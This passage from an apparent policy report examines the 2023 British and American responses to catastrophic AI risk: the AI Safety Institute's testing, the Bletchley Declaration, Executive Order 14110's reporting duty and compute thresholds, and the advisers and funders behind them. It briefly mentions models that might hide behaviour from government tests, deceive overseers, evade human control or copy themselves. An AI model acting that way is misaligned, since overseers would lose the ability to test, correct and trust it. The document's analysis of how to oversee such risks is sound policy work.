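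There was still a risk that companies would see the tests and train their models to pass them while hiding the behaviour the tests were meant to find. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information, so they had to find indirect questions. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the institute that grew out of the taskforce, told TIME that in tests related to biological weapons, the testers ask for detailed help with a harmless virus, because a model that can give it can do the same for a dangerous one.

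These tests can find a danger but cannot show that a model is safe. Irving said that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that, at least with the access the institute had, some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. He did not rule out asking for the weights again.

Officials also learned from the affair how little power they had. Britain had no law that could make a company hand over anything, so a company that disliked the tests could withdraw. TIME reports that officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Relying on companies' goodwill is a serious weakness in a safety inspector, and it resulted directly from the decision in March not to legislate.

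### Sunak's speech of 26 October

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) gave the fullest statement of the government's position in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He read out the one-sentence statement on extinction. The government published its own analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak called publishing it a highly unusual step.

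He also told the public not to lose sleep over this. He said some experts thought extinction would never happen, but leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the people building AI were worried. This is a standard argument for insuring against a disaster even if it is unlikely.

Sunak then concluded that companies, the only ones testing their models, should not be left "marking their own homework". But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His answer to both concerns was an AI safety institute, which would let the state learn what the models could do.

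The two positions are consistent if the government learns quickly and then decides whether to legislate. They are harder to defend if learning takes years, because companies keep releasing more capable models in the meantime. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, objected that the plan would identify problems over time but had no mechanism for limiting the harm, so companies would still be checking the safety of their own models. This seems partly unfair, since Sunak was proposing outside testers, but he gave them no power to stop a release.

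### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Its best-known result came on the first morning, when the signatories of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm could come from intentional misuse or unintended problems of control, and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

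The Declaration also covers bias, privacy, human rights, fairness and the use of AI in jobs and housing, all before it turns to the most capable models. A government could sign it for these passages, or for those on economic opportunity, without thinking much about loss of control.

The declaration's commitments are light. No signatory promised to pass a law, and the text sets no deadlines for policy, no limits on what companies may build and no penalties for inaction. The signatories resolved to cooperate, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also agreed to develop policies based on risk, while accepting that countries might take different approaches, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They said that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to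 be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangers.

Reports of the number of signatories to the Bletchley Declaration vary between 27 and 29. The official list has 28 countries and the European Union. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), a Reuters report, gives the same count. Ritchie and colleagues count 29 signatories, which is also correct if the EU counts as one. Their figure of 27 countries attending is probably the same list without the host. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

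China's signature was the hardest to get. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, and organisers were not sure it would accept. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that both those who wanted to exclude China and those who thought it would never sign had been wrong. He could fairly claim the signature as a success, although the vagueness of the text must have made it easier for everyone to sign.

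### The agreement on testing

On the second day, a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. In his closing speech, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, counts this among the summit's concrete results. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, credited 28 governments with jointly committing to safety tests for advanced models.

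The published text is weaker than that, and fewer governments supported it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. Governments said they would plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and would share results where it was safe. The companies accepted a responsibility to test their models, but the text does not oblige them to give any government a model before releasing it.

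In its report to the UK Parliament, the government described a firmer agreement than the one in the public text, welcoming commitments from the companies to work with the new institute to allow testing before release. There may have been private promises that went further than the public text. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed, if at all, from the access he had already announced in June.

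This vagueness had consequences within months. By the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had let the institute test a model before release, according to a Politico report cited in a Center for AI Safety newsletter. By January 2025, TIME counted at least three such tests, covering Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Sunak had also wanted an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports to governments on the state of climate science. The countries at the summit agreed to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead the first report. South Korea and France offered to host further summits.

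### The AI Safety Institute

On 2 November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as its chair. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's purpose as preventing sudden advances in AI from surprising Britain and humanity. Its first job was to have tests ready for the models that companies expected to release in 2024. It covered risks from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control of AI. It would also have priority access to new public supercomputers.

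The institute is the best evidence that the government meant what it said, because recruiting, paying and housing a technical team requires continued spending, unlike a speech or a declaration with no deadlines. Sunak promised to fund this work for the rest of the decade. According to TIME, the institute's £100 million was about ten times the budget of the American institute that the Biden administration announced the same week.

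The government was still spending far more on acquiring and using AI than on guarding against its risks. In the spring, ministers had committed around £900 million to computing power, mainly for a new supercomputer. In the October speech announcing the institute, Sunak added £100 million for using AI in medical research.

The new American institute was one of several moves that made the week awkward for the British hosts. Biden signed his executive order on the Monday, and Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London during the summit. Anand Menon, a British political scientist, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, responded to such comments by telling Perrigo that the aim was to share the work, not hoard it.

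### The critics and the government's replies

Many critics thought the government was worrying about the wrong dangers. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that ministers cared too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about harm AI was already doing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted that thinking about long-term risks would achieve much, because extrapolation often gives results no better than chance. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that civil society groups at the summit called on governments to put well-established harms first, and that trade unions did the same in a separate letter.

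Tarassenko's point is a good argument against confident forecasts, but Sunak had said that the extreme risks were uncertain and probably unlikely. The claim about present harms is stronger, because officials have limited time and the harms were not in doubt. The government responded by adding bias and misinformation to the institute's remit, and both also appear in the Declaration. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, an American research group, said that the summit had seemed almost entirely concerned with distant harms until late in the preparations, and welcomed the change.

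Kak was one of only three civil society representatives at the table with the leaders, and she told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself and strengthen a few large companies. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society guests at a supposedly global event came from Britain and the United States. She also said that even people in the room could not follow most of the important decisions.

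Ministers answered the complaint about the guest list by pointing out that the summit included academics and civil society as well as companies, which was true but did not address the numbers. The complaint about industry influence is difficult to assess. The company heads had some part in the decision to hold the summit, and they got an outcome with no binding rules. But the government had already ruled out new rules in March, before it met them, so they do not seem to have talked Sunak out of regulating.

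Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's spokesman on technology, attacked the lack of rules, calling Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of risks that could end their way of life and then said he would not hurry to act. Sunak's defence was the argument he had made in October, that the state should understand the technology before making laws about it. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was missing out on the benefits of AI, and that frightening people too much would keep it out of hospitals and transport. A minister who believed this could sincerely support testing but be reluctant to legislate.

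Some people who feared an AI catastrophe were pleased. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of the most outspoken people on the subject, told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". He saw the summit as laying the groundwork for policy rather than making it. Outside the gates, protesters from the campaign group Pause AI called for a halt to training the largest models.

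### How far Britain went

By March the British government was paying slight attention to catastrophic AI risk, with a few lines in a long document about growth. The joint statement of 24 May made that attention plain. The government came to accept the risk over the summer, and had done so explicitly by 26 October, when the prime minister described loss of control as a real, if unlikely, danger. In the Declaration, 27 other countries and the EU accepted the risk in a weaker form. If a government did nothing else, its agreement to a single sentence about catastrophic harm is little proof that it took the risk seriously.

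Britain also reached the priority grade, which the US Senate as a whole did not. Sunak put his own time into the subject, and his government gave it money, a permanent staff and a great deal of diplomatic effort. Part of the motive was national prestige, but the scale measures actions, not motives. Ministers first intended the taskforce's April budget mainly for other things, so it counts towards this grade only from June, when they changed its purpose.

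The British government took no binding action. In February 2024 it predicted that all countries would eventually want some compulsory rules for the most capable models, as Ritchie and colleagues record, but it still proposed none. Its own white paper had raised the idea of making developers report large models, judged by training compute. The US government was the first to impose such a duty, on 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park.

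## What did the US executive order do about catastrophic risk?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made companies tell the US government when they were training very large AI models and what their safety tests had found. This went further than anything the Senate or the British government did that year, since neither imposed any duty on AI developers. But companies did not have to test their models, officials gained no power to stop a release, and most of the order dealt with other subjects, from discrimination in housing to visas for engineers.

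### From the White House meeting to the signing

Officials began by hosting Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House on 4 May. The White House (2023) lists the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, among the attendees. Biden told the company heads that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fortune (2023). By June, Zients's office was preparing federal action on AI, and top officials were meeting two or three times a week.

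The first result was a set of promises. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. The first three bear most directly on catastrophic risk:

- The companies would *red-team* their models, meaning that testers, some of them from outside the company, would try to make a model do harm. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment and the ability of a model to copy itself, as well as bias and discrimination.
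- They would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- They would protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves, including their own staff.

The other five commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated pictures and sound, public reports on each model, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien called this explicit focus on frontier models notable. This limit also meant the companies had promised little about the products they were already selling.

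The White House called the companies' voluntary promises a first step towards binding obligations. It announced in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that an executive order was on the way. Eight more companies joined in September.

Biden took a strong personal interest, at least according to his staff. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, quotes Zients recalling that the president told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. On 26 October, the day Sunak gave his speech on AI, Biden went through the order with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

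The best-known story about the order is that Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". This is weak evidence that fear of rogue AI shaped the order. Reed was publicising the order to reporters, and his other examples of what had alarmed Biden were fake pictures of Biden and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The Associated Press links these fakes to Biden's decision to make labelling AI-generated content a priority.

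### How much of the order concerned catastrophic risk

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long and covers far more than safety. The order required officials to write guidance on algorithms that screen tenants and on pay for workers whom AI monitors, promote competition in the chip industry, and report to the president on AI in courts and prisons. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to deal with such harms, and Boak and O'Brien describe the pressure as significant.

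Counting the order's requirements gives a rough idea of how much of it dealt with catastrophic risk. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's research institute HAI, divides the order into 150 requirements, nearly all of them tasks for government bodies. Its tracker labels each one by subject. In the table, the strict count includes requirements on testing and overseeing powerful models, on weapons of mass destruction, and on government data that could help someone build such weapons. The loose count adds requirements on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, since an attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe but usually would not be.

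| Subject | Requirements | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards and testing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dangerous federal data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Military use of AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything outside the safety section | 120 | 0 | 0 |
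| **Total** | **150** | **16 (11%)** | **25 (17%)** |

So between a tenth and a sixth of the order concerned catastrophic risk. Even the strict count is slightly high, because some of the safety standards also cover ordinary reliability. The order had 21 requirements about hiring AI experts into the government, more than the strict count for catastrophic risk.

A count like this gives a study the same weight as a duty on a whole industry. The safety section is more prominent when measured by length, filling about eight and a half of the order's 36 pages. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements in that section had a fixed deadline, compared with half of those on workers and on privacy. This may show urgency, though it is also easier to set a deadline for a report on biological weapons than for the protection of civil rights, which is ongoing work.

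*On the Executive Order*, a blogger's close reading from the time, concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports", almost all from within government. That is a fair summary of the order's 150 requirements. The main exception is the duty on AI developers.

### The reporting duty

Biden based this reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. At the signing, he compared its use here to mobilising the country for war or developing Covid vaccines. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports.

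The duty fell on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to be good at them. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

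- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The order never mentions extinction, but its legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that could deceive their overseers, as well as those that could help people make nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had described this kind of loss of control to senators in July. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, which makes sense because a user who has the weights may be able to remove them.

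Developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held the model weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, on which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, would issue guidance. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list overlaps a good deal with the July commitments, so companies now had to report on work that most of the leading ones had already promised to do.

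| | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Duty under the Defense Production Act |
| Testing | Companies promise to test | Companies report the results of tests |
| Model weights | Companies promise to protect them | Companies report how they protect them |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden, 2023), Biden described the order as stronger than it was. He said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and would share "rigorous independent test results". The order's text contains neither requirement. A company that had run no tests for biological weapons would have had no results to send, and one whose tests went badly could have reported them and released the model anyway.

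Even so, this was binding action, the highest of the four levels of uptake. The Commerce Department could now demand some information from companies about their models, whereas Britain had to rely on their goodwill for any. On 26 January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department was using the act to survey companies about new models and safety results. Three days later the White House declared the requirement fulfilled. Stanford HAI rated it only "in progress", because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply or given other details.

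### The compute thresholds

Nobody can know before training whether a model will be able to deceive its overseers, so officials used a simpler test, training compute, to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a model that specialises in biology could presumably be dangerous at a much smaller size.

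A common rule of thumb makes these numbers easier to interpret:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads in training. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

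Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a sixteenth of the general threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. A model four times larger, trained on four times as much text, would have been just over the threshold.

OpenAI has not published the compute it used for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore probably covered no general-purpose model on sale when Biden signed it. Like the July commitments, it was meant for the next generation of models. That was a reasonable choice if the models of 2023 were not yet dangerous, which is roughly what Altman and Amodei had told the Senate. It also meant the order placed little burden on the industry at first, since a company had no obligations under the threshold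 until it planned a model using several times as much compute as GPT-4.

The biological threshold was much easier to reach. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of genetic data, would exceed it by using 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Such a model does not clearly fit the order's definition, which describes models trained on broad data for a wide range of uses.

Altman had told senators in May that any compute threshold would have to change over time, and the order instructed the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly.

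Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, whatever the clusters were used for. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with very fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient, but officials would have known who owned the machines needed for a covered model before anyone trained one. The Commerce Department also had to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and it published a draft in January 2024.

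### Biological weapons and made-to-order DNA

The order treated biological weapons in more detail than any other catastrophic risk. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend rules for models that could. It required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

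The executive order's most practical measure was screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, which had little to do with AI models themselves. Laboratories routinely buy this material from commercial suppliers, and someone who wanted to build a virus might buy pieces of it the same way. An attacker with instructions from an AI model would still need the material, so checking purchases might stop an attack even if every safeguard on the model had failed.

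The White House science office had to write a framework for this screening, covering which sequences are dangerous and how suppliers should check their customers. Biden had no general power to make suppliers follow it, so he put conditions on federal research funding. Within 180 days of the framework, agencies that fund life sciences research were to require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that complied. Homeland Security would then test whether the screening worked. This left a gap, because buyers without a federal grant could still use a supplier that did not screen. The science office published its framework on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline.

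The order was less decisive about models whose weights anyone can download, on which senators had heard conflicting advice. It called for a public consultation and a report on their benefits and risks within 270 days.

### The US institute and Harris's speech

The order gave NIST the job of writing guidelines for testing AI. To help with that work, the administration separately created an AI safety institute, which the order does not mention. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November at the US embassy in London, while Sunak's summit was opening at Bletchley Park. The institute, which the Commerce Department placed under NIST, would develop standards for safety and testing and provide places where researchers could evaluate models. Raimondo named its leaders the following February.

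Harris (2023) used most of *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* to argue for a broader idea of safety. She acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger the existence of humanity, and said these threats demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said governments had to address the "full spectrum" of risk.

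Biden's executive order covered models that evade human control, but when Harris spoke two days after he signed it, both of her examples of threats to humanity were forms of misuse. Sunak had emphasized extreme risks, including loss of control, though he did not deny the everyday harms.

In her rhetorical questions, she uses "existential" to mean any disaster in a person's life, so the word no longer distinguishes extinction from a wrongful arrest. Her practical point does not depend on the word, though. A government can work on both kinds of harm, and the order addressed both. A White House official's background note, which The American Presidency Project (2023) reproduces, described the aim as covering everything from "potentially catastrophic risks" to harms already happening.

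Sunak spoke more about catastrophe and Harris more about everyday harm, but Sunak did not want to legislate yet. Harris, by contrast, called the voluntary commitments a minimum and said that without regulation some companies would put profit before public safety.

### What the president could do without Congress

A president can use an executive order to tell executive branch agencies how to use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but not to create new ones. Biden could demand information because the Defense Production Act allowed it, and he could attach conditions to research grants because his agencies awarded them. A licensing system like the one Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in September would have needed a new law.

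The order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without the money could not carry out its tasks. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fall outside its definition of an agency, and Biden could only encourage them to act. The order also gives private citizens no right to sue the government for failing to comply.

A later president can cancel an executive order without Congress's approval. Stanford HAI pointed this out two weeks after the signing, and suggested that the tight deadlines might reflect a wish to finish as much as possible before Biden's term ended. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

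At the signing, Biden said that "we still need Congress to act", and he planned to meet Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group of senators the next day. He asked for laws to limit the personal data that technology companies collect, especially from children, and to ban advertising targeted at children, but he did not ask Congress to make the reporting duty permanent. In London, Harris called for legislation to strengthen AI safety "without stifling innovation", but did not specify what it should require.

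## Why did officials move so quickly?

ChatGPT explains when officials turned to AI, but not why some of them focused on catastrophic risk. That had more to do with warnings from well-known scientists and company heads, and with advisers who had thought about the danger for years and had proposals ready. Politicians' own motives then helped shape the form of the response. The idea that AI companies wanted rules they could shape is the weakest of the common explanations, although the companies did help keep much of the response voluntary.

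### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known theory of sudden policy change comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, who published it in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon did not think that officials notice a problem, ask for options and choose the best one. He described three streams of activity that mostly run separately:

- In the *problem stream*, far more problems compete for officials' attention than they can deal with. Attention can lurch to one of them after a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that puts an issue on the political agenda.
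- In the *policy stream*, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups work on proposals, often before anyone in power wants them.
- In the *politics stream*, officials gain or lose the motive and the opportunity to act, for example because the national mood shifts or an election changes who is in charge.

A *policy window* is the short period when the three streams of problems, policies and politics meet, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention shifts faster than proposals can be developed, people with a proposal ready have a large advantage. In the slow preparation, called *softening up*, advocates try out an idea over lunch, in papers and at hearings until other specialists find it workable, affordable and politically acceptable. Kingdon also thought that a dramatic event may not hold officials' attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the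 back of people's minds".

Multiple streams theory is easy to misuse. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that its flexible metaphor is a weakness because most scholars apply it superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited its main texts, but only 334 that met their test for applying it. Almost any quick decision looks in hindsight like three streams meeting. A more informative approach is to ask what else should have happened if each explanation of the 2023 response were the main one.

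### Officials could try the technology themselves

ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because nothing had gone wrong and officials could try it at their desks. If it was the main reason they moved so quickly, we would expect them to have become interested within months, wherever people could use the chatbot, and to have worried mostly about things it visibly did.

Officials' interest in AI in general fits this explanation well. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, wrote in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (PoliticsHome) that ChatGPT had "sparked a fire in the imaginations of business, policymakers, and the public". The senators who spoke in May 2023 worried about cloned voices, false voting information and imitation songs, all of which their own staff could produce in a few minutes.

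ChatGPT's release explains officials' concern about catastrophic risk much less well. Britain's white paper appeared four months after the release and still favoured light regulation, though it may have reflected older thinking because white papers take a long time to write. But on 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported Stuart Russell's complaint that ministers still wanted a light touch, despite civil servants' warnings that AI could create an existential threat. By then, ministers had had more than five months to try ChatGPT. Seeing a chatbot write poems does not suggest to most people that a later version might escape human control, so someone has to make that argument.

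### Scientists and company heads vouched for the danger

If warnings from eminent people were the main cause, politicians would probably have changed their positions soon after the warnings, referred to them, and changed their positions most when they heard the warnings in person.

Sunak's behaviour matches this quite closely. His government first mentioned "existential threats" in a public statement on the day he met three company heads, and in June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks, as TIME records. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) noted the next day that the government had started briefing journalists about a tougher approach as scientists issued apocalyptic warnings and people panicked about ChatGPT.

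Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, thought Sunak began seriously sounding the alarm only after the pause letter in March. Until then, he said, "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Tudorache was defending a rival approach, so he had a reason to make the British look late, but the dates of public statements support his account.

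It makes sense that officials would rely on eminent people. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that policymakers never have enough information to settle a question themselves, so they decide whom to trust. A minister who cannot check whether a future AI will deceive its testers can still notice that the people building it are worried.

The warnings had less effect in the Senate. Richard Blumenthal took them up in July, but his colleagues heard the same witnesses and kept asking about elections and privacy. Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that AI could end the human race had drawn no comparable response. Warnings backed by eminent people seem to have influenced politicians who were already paying attention to AI and had some reason to listen.

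### People who knew the subject were already close to government

In Kingdon's terms, advisers and think tanks belong mainly to the policy stream. If they were the main cause, the measures on catastrophic risk should resemble proposals they had written and come from the offices where they worked.

In Britain, some Downing Street advisers had been worried about AI for some time. James Phillips was a science and technology adviser, one of the "weirdos and misfits" recruited by Boris Johnson's chief aide, Dominic Cummings. In *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023), an essay published just before the summit, he recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and became increasingly alarmed. He said some of the researchers were frightened by what they were building and believed they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew. Phillips wrote this after the government had changed course,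 and people tend to remember themselves as more prescient than they were. But Russell's remark about civil servants, made before the change, also suggests that some officials took the danger seriously before ministers did.

Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times in April 2023 that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his advice to AI companies to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight. His appointment to run the government's taskforce two months later was probably more a result of the change in Downing Street than a cause of it, because ministers knew his views when they chose him.

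The other was Phillips himself. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote *A New National Purpose*, a report on AI for Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. It called for a major expansion of the government's existing AI plans so that Britain could lead in "safe and successful" development. Support from both main parties makes a policy easier to adopt. But the report came out in June, after the Downing Street meeting, so it can only have helped a policy that was already under way.

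### The American network

The American network was larger and had more money. About four years before ChatGPT, Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on AI risk, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy.

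Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises its findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay for staff in this way.

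Blumenthal's fellow may not explain his interest in catastrophic AI risk. Heinrich, Rounds and Young also had fellows, yet the forums they ran with Schumer gave the subject only one morning. A senator who already cares about AI is also more likely to want a fellow who understands it.

The evidence on the executive order is better. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Matheny by then led, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND staff were particularly involved in section 4, on safety, which contains the duty to report large training runs. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September.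 By then the White House had been working on the order for months, so RAND may have been recommending measures it knew were already in the draft.

If Politico was right about the drafts, RAND most influenced the part of the order that dealt with catastrophic risk. This is about as close as the public evidence comes to showing that a proposal from the policy stream became a binding duty.

The network does not explain the timing, though. Matheny and Buchanan were in the White House before ChatGPT was released, and Buchanan became known for the restrictions on chip exports to China that the administration introduced in October 2022. Competing with China already had political support. Officials took up catastrophic risk only when a later opportunity arose, and by then people who had worked on the subject for years were close to government.

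In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant argued that AI risk had become respectable because the communities concerned with it had spent 20 years laying the groundwork. This is plausible, but the claim comes from someone inside those communities.

### The charge of undue influence

Critics saw the same network as a scandal, and Lazzaro's article called its influence covert. One complaint was about conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In autumn 2023, when RAND was helping with the order, Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year, according to Cruz's letter. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it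 was "a conflict of interest" for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write the laws governing it.

Other critics feared that a focus on distant dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now. Cruz had nearly the opposite worry, that the order would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Most of his letter is about an alleged plan to censor speech, so he was hardly a neutral judge of RAND.

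In response to the accusations, a RAND spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz's unsympathetic summary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship programme with Open Philanthropy funding, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select fellows by ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

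Open Philanthropy explained its worries about advanced AI in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the funders promoted the risk to benefit the company. The broader complaint still stands, because sincere donors can also have too much influence over policy. Few people would be reassured about a dozen oil-funded fellows working on energy bills if they learned that the funder sincerely believed in oil.

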